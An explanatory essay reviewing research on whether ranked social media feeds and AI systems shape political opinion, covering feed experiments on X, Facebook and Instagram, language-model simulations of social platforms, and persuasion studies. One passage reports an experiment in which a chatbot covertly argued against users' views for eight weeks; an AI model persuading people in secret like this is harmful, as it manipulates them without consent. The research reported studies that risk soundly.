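The ranked tweets were modestly more partisan and hostile towards political opponents than the chronological ones, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.24 would mean that a random ranked tweet was more partisan than a random chronological one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations among political tweets.

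Users also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, and they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological ones. This supports Chapman's view that a system built to hold attention can give people politics they wouldn't choose. But showing users what they said they wanted would not have ended the division into political camps. When Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets users said they valued, it contained less hostility, mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

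Ranking also changed whose posts people saw. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in users' feeds in 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and around the time he renamed it X. Compared with the chronological feed, political activists' share of posts was 27% higher in the ranked feed and news organizations' share was 58% lower. Someone worried about institutions losing their authority could reasonably be more troubled by this shift than by the extra anger.

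### Do they change minds?

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested the effect of hostile posts directly. In summer 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they scrolled. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved hostile posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unchanged throughout.

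Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees, as a measure of affective polarization, or dislike of people in the opposing political camp. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. The true effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice the estimates.

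Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to roughly three years of rising partisan dislike in the United States. The effect of a week of reordering can't keep accumulating at the same rate, because a person cooling by 2.5 degrees a week would cool by 130 degrees in a year on a 100-degree scale. The effect must level off or fade, but researchers can't tell how soon from a survey taken the day after the experiment.

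The experiment does establish that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It also shows that the change is hard to notice, since 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X.

One result fits poorly with the selection argument, which supposes that outrage attracts more engagement than calm. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This may be partly because X had already ranked the participants' feeds. If the moderate posts X shows are mostly those predicted to get as much engagement as hostile ones, the two kinds will perform alike in the feed even if hostile posts get more engagement overall.

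Reordering the posts also didn't measurably change how long people spent on X or how often they shared. A platform might therefore be able to show less hostility without losing much business, although a loss too small for this experiment to detect could still matter to an advertising company.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking instead of one they had designed. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the study and the rest the ranked one, so the researchers could study the effect of switching in either direction.

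Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on a combined index of policy priorities and current events. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21). They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party allegiance and affective polarization did not measurably change.

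So a commercial feed can change political opinions within weeks. It is less clear that it did so in the way Chapman describes. Opinions moved in one direction, apparently much more among Republicans and independents than among Democrats, so two camps were not driving each other apart. The opinions were also familiar and had prominent human advocates, so the feed amplified existing views. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects may depend on what a platform's owner wants, which would make the result less unintended than artificial ideology is supposed to be. But they also cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk owned it.

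Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence suggested that feed ranking had little effect on political beliefs. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds. The change altered the political content these users saw and reduced their engagement, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes or polarization. Other experiments from the same collaboration, also published in 2023, found no effect on beliefs either.

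The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The Meta researchers found no effect when they took ranking away from people who were used to it, and neither did Gauthier and colleagues when they did the same on X. Opinions changed only among people who were new to the ranked feed or at least had not used it recently.

### Would the camps form anyway?

A sceptic might think that people would sort themselves into hostile camps whatever the ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built an artificial platform to look into this. Its 500 users were language models, each with a written profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the simulated users posted about the news, reposted each other and chose whom to follow. The researchers measured segregation with the formula

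$$EI = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

where $E$ is the number of links between the parties and $I$ the number within them. A value of −1 means complete segregation. The average was −0.84, so only about 8% of links crossed party lines.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that segregation can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform doesn't quite show this, because it filled half of each user's timeline with popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of recommendation. A better test is the version that showed the newest posts instead of the popular ones. Attention became much more even, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users remained just as segregated, and the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger.

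Of the five other changes they tried, favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced segregation the most, raising the share of links across party lines to about 13%. If real people behaved like this, ending engagement ranking would leave Chapman's rival camps largely intact.

There is good reason to doubt that they would, because the result depends heavily on how the profiles are worded, as Törnberg later helped to show. The profiles turned survey answers into instructions, such as telling a simulated user that it was a strong Democrat who loved Joe Biden and hated Donald Trump. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, kept the platform the same and deleted such statements. With the full profiles, almost no links connected users from different parties. Many more did once the statements about love, hatred and party membership were removed.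 When the researchers also deleted past votes, the share of cross-party links approached the 21.5% found among American state legislators on Twitter.

People answering a survey give an opinion on every subject it covers, including ones they rarely think about. A language model given those opinions in its instructions may act on all of them all the time. Michailidis and colleagues suggest this as one explanation. They don't claim to have found the correct profile, since no version matched all the real figures they checked.

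Simulated users can also be too mild. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), they tended to drift towards neutral positions, and the researchers judged such simulations far from ready to make numerical predictions. The method may still help in choosing which designs to test with people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that 13,835 simulated users responded to extra news posts in the same direction as people in a comparable experiment. But a result that changes when someone deletes a few lines from the profiles is weak evidence about whether camps need a recommender.

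### What happens when people refuse

The simplest way to refuse a recommender is to switch it off. In the X experiment, 3,759 people began on the ranked feed. Seven weeks later, those who had moved to the chronological feed held much the same opinions as those who had stayed.

Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. Participants who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A more thorough refusal would therefore include turning off the ranking, then going through the list of followed accounts and unfollowing some of them.

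This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment might differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they see, and so might react differently to the same posts. Seven weeks may also be too short to undo effects that built up over years.

Leaving a platform seems to do more. Gauthier and colleagues describe two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook. In 2018, deactivation reduced political polarization. During the 2020 election, it reduced people's reported net votes for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These findings are encouraging for anyone who wants to refuse, but they are weak evidence about recommenders in particular, because people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, the advertisements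 and the arguments in the comments, and regain the time they spent there.

Chapman asks people to reject the ideology itself, which these experiments did not try. Researchers could test this by teaching a random half of a group to ask how a proposal would work, leaving everyone's feeds alone, and comparing the two halves' opinions months later. If the training made no difference, personal refusal would be hard to defend as a remedy.

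### Can a machine talk people into it?

Artificial ideology is more frightening when software writes the messages as well as choosing them, and language models have become very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, even when these experts had researched their subjects and stood to win £1,000. The advantage seemed to come from giving more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

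In these experiments, people had a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

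Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not shown up outside them.

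This is good evidence against the fear that a machine could change people's opinions while they are busy with something else, but weaker evidence against Chapman's version. The chatbot argued against what people already thought, while a recommender can succeed by giving them more of what they like. The chatbot also stuck to one assigned position, so there was no selection among thousands of messages for the few that spread. And it worked in private, whereas a person who picks up an ideology from a feed can see other people supporting it, which may persuade them more than any argument.

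### From weeks to years

The experiments with real users lasted between ten days and a few months, but the ideologies Chapman worries about might take years to form. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking can change what people write, and that these posts then appear in chronological feeds too, so their audit may understate ranking's effects.

Null results like Meta's can't rule out Chapman's claim, because an ideology that social media feeds helped create would also reach people with chronological feeds. These results don't support the claim either, and without a test it could fail, it remains a suspicion.

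One approach would be to compare whole communities. A company could use engagement ranking in some cities and chronological feeds in others for several years, so that most of a person's friends had the same kind of feed. Without a company's help, researchers could compare how places with many Twitter users and places with few changed after Twitter introduced ranking in 2016. Those places would differ in other ways too, so the results would be less certain.

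Researchers would also need to measure how opinions are connected. An ideology ties opinions together, so a new one should connect opinions that used to be unrelated. For example, people's views on vaccines might be unrelated to their views on cycle lanes one year, but predict them well five years later. If recommenders had made that connection, it should appear earlier and more strongly in the communities with ranked feeds. Old posts and ranking records should also show that widely shared posts joined the two subjects before any party or well-known writer did.

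A smaller test could have many separate groups of volunteers write and share posts on private platforms for months. Half the groups would have feeds ranked by engagement, and half would see posts chronologically. The participants would have to be real people, because simulated users depend so much on their instructions. If the ranked groups more often arrived at a shared villain and programme that no member had brought with them, Chapman would have evidence that feeds can create ideologies. If both kinds of group did so equally often, engagement ranking would seem at most to amplify ideologies.
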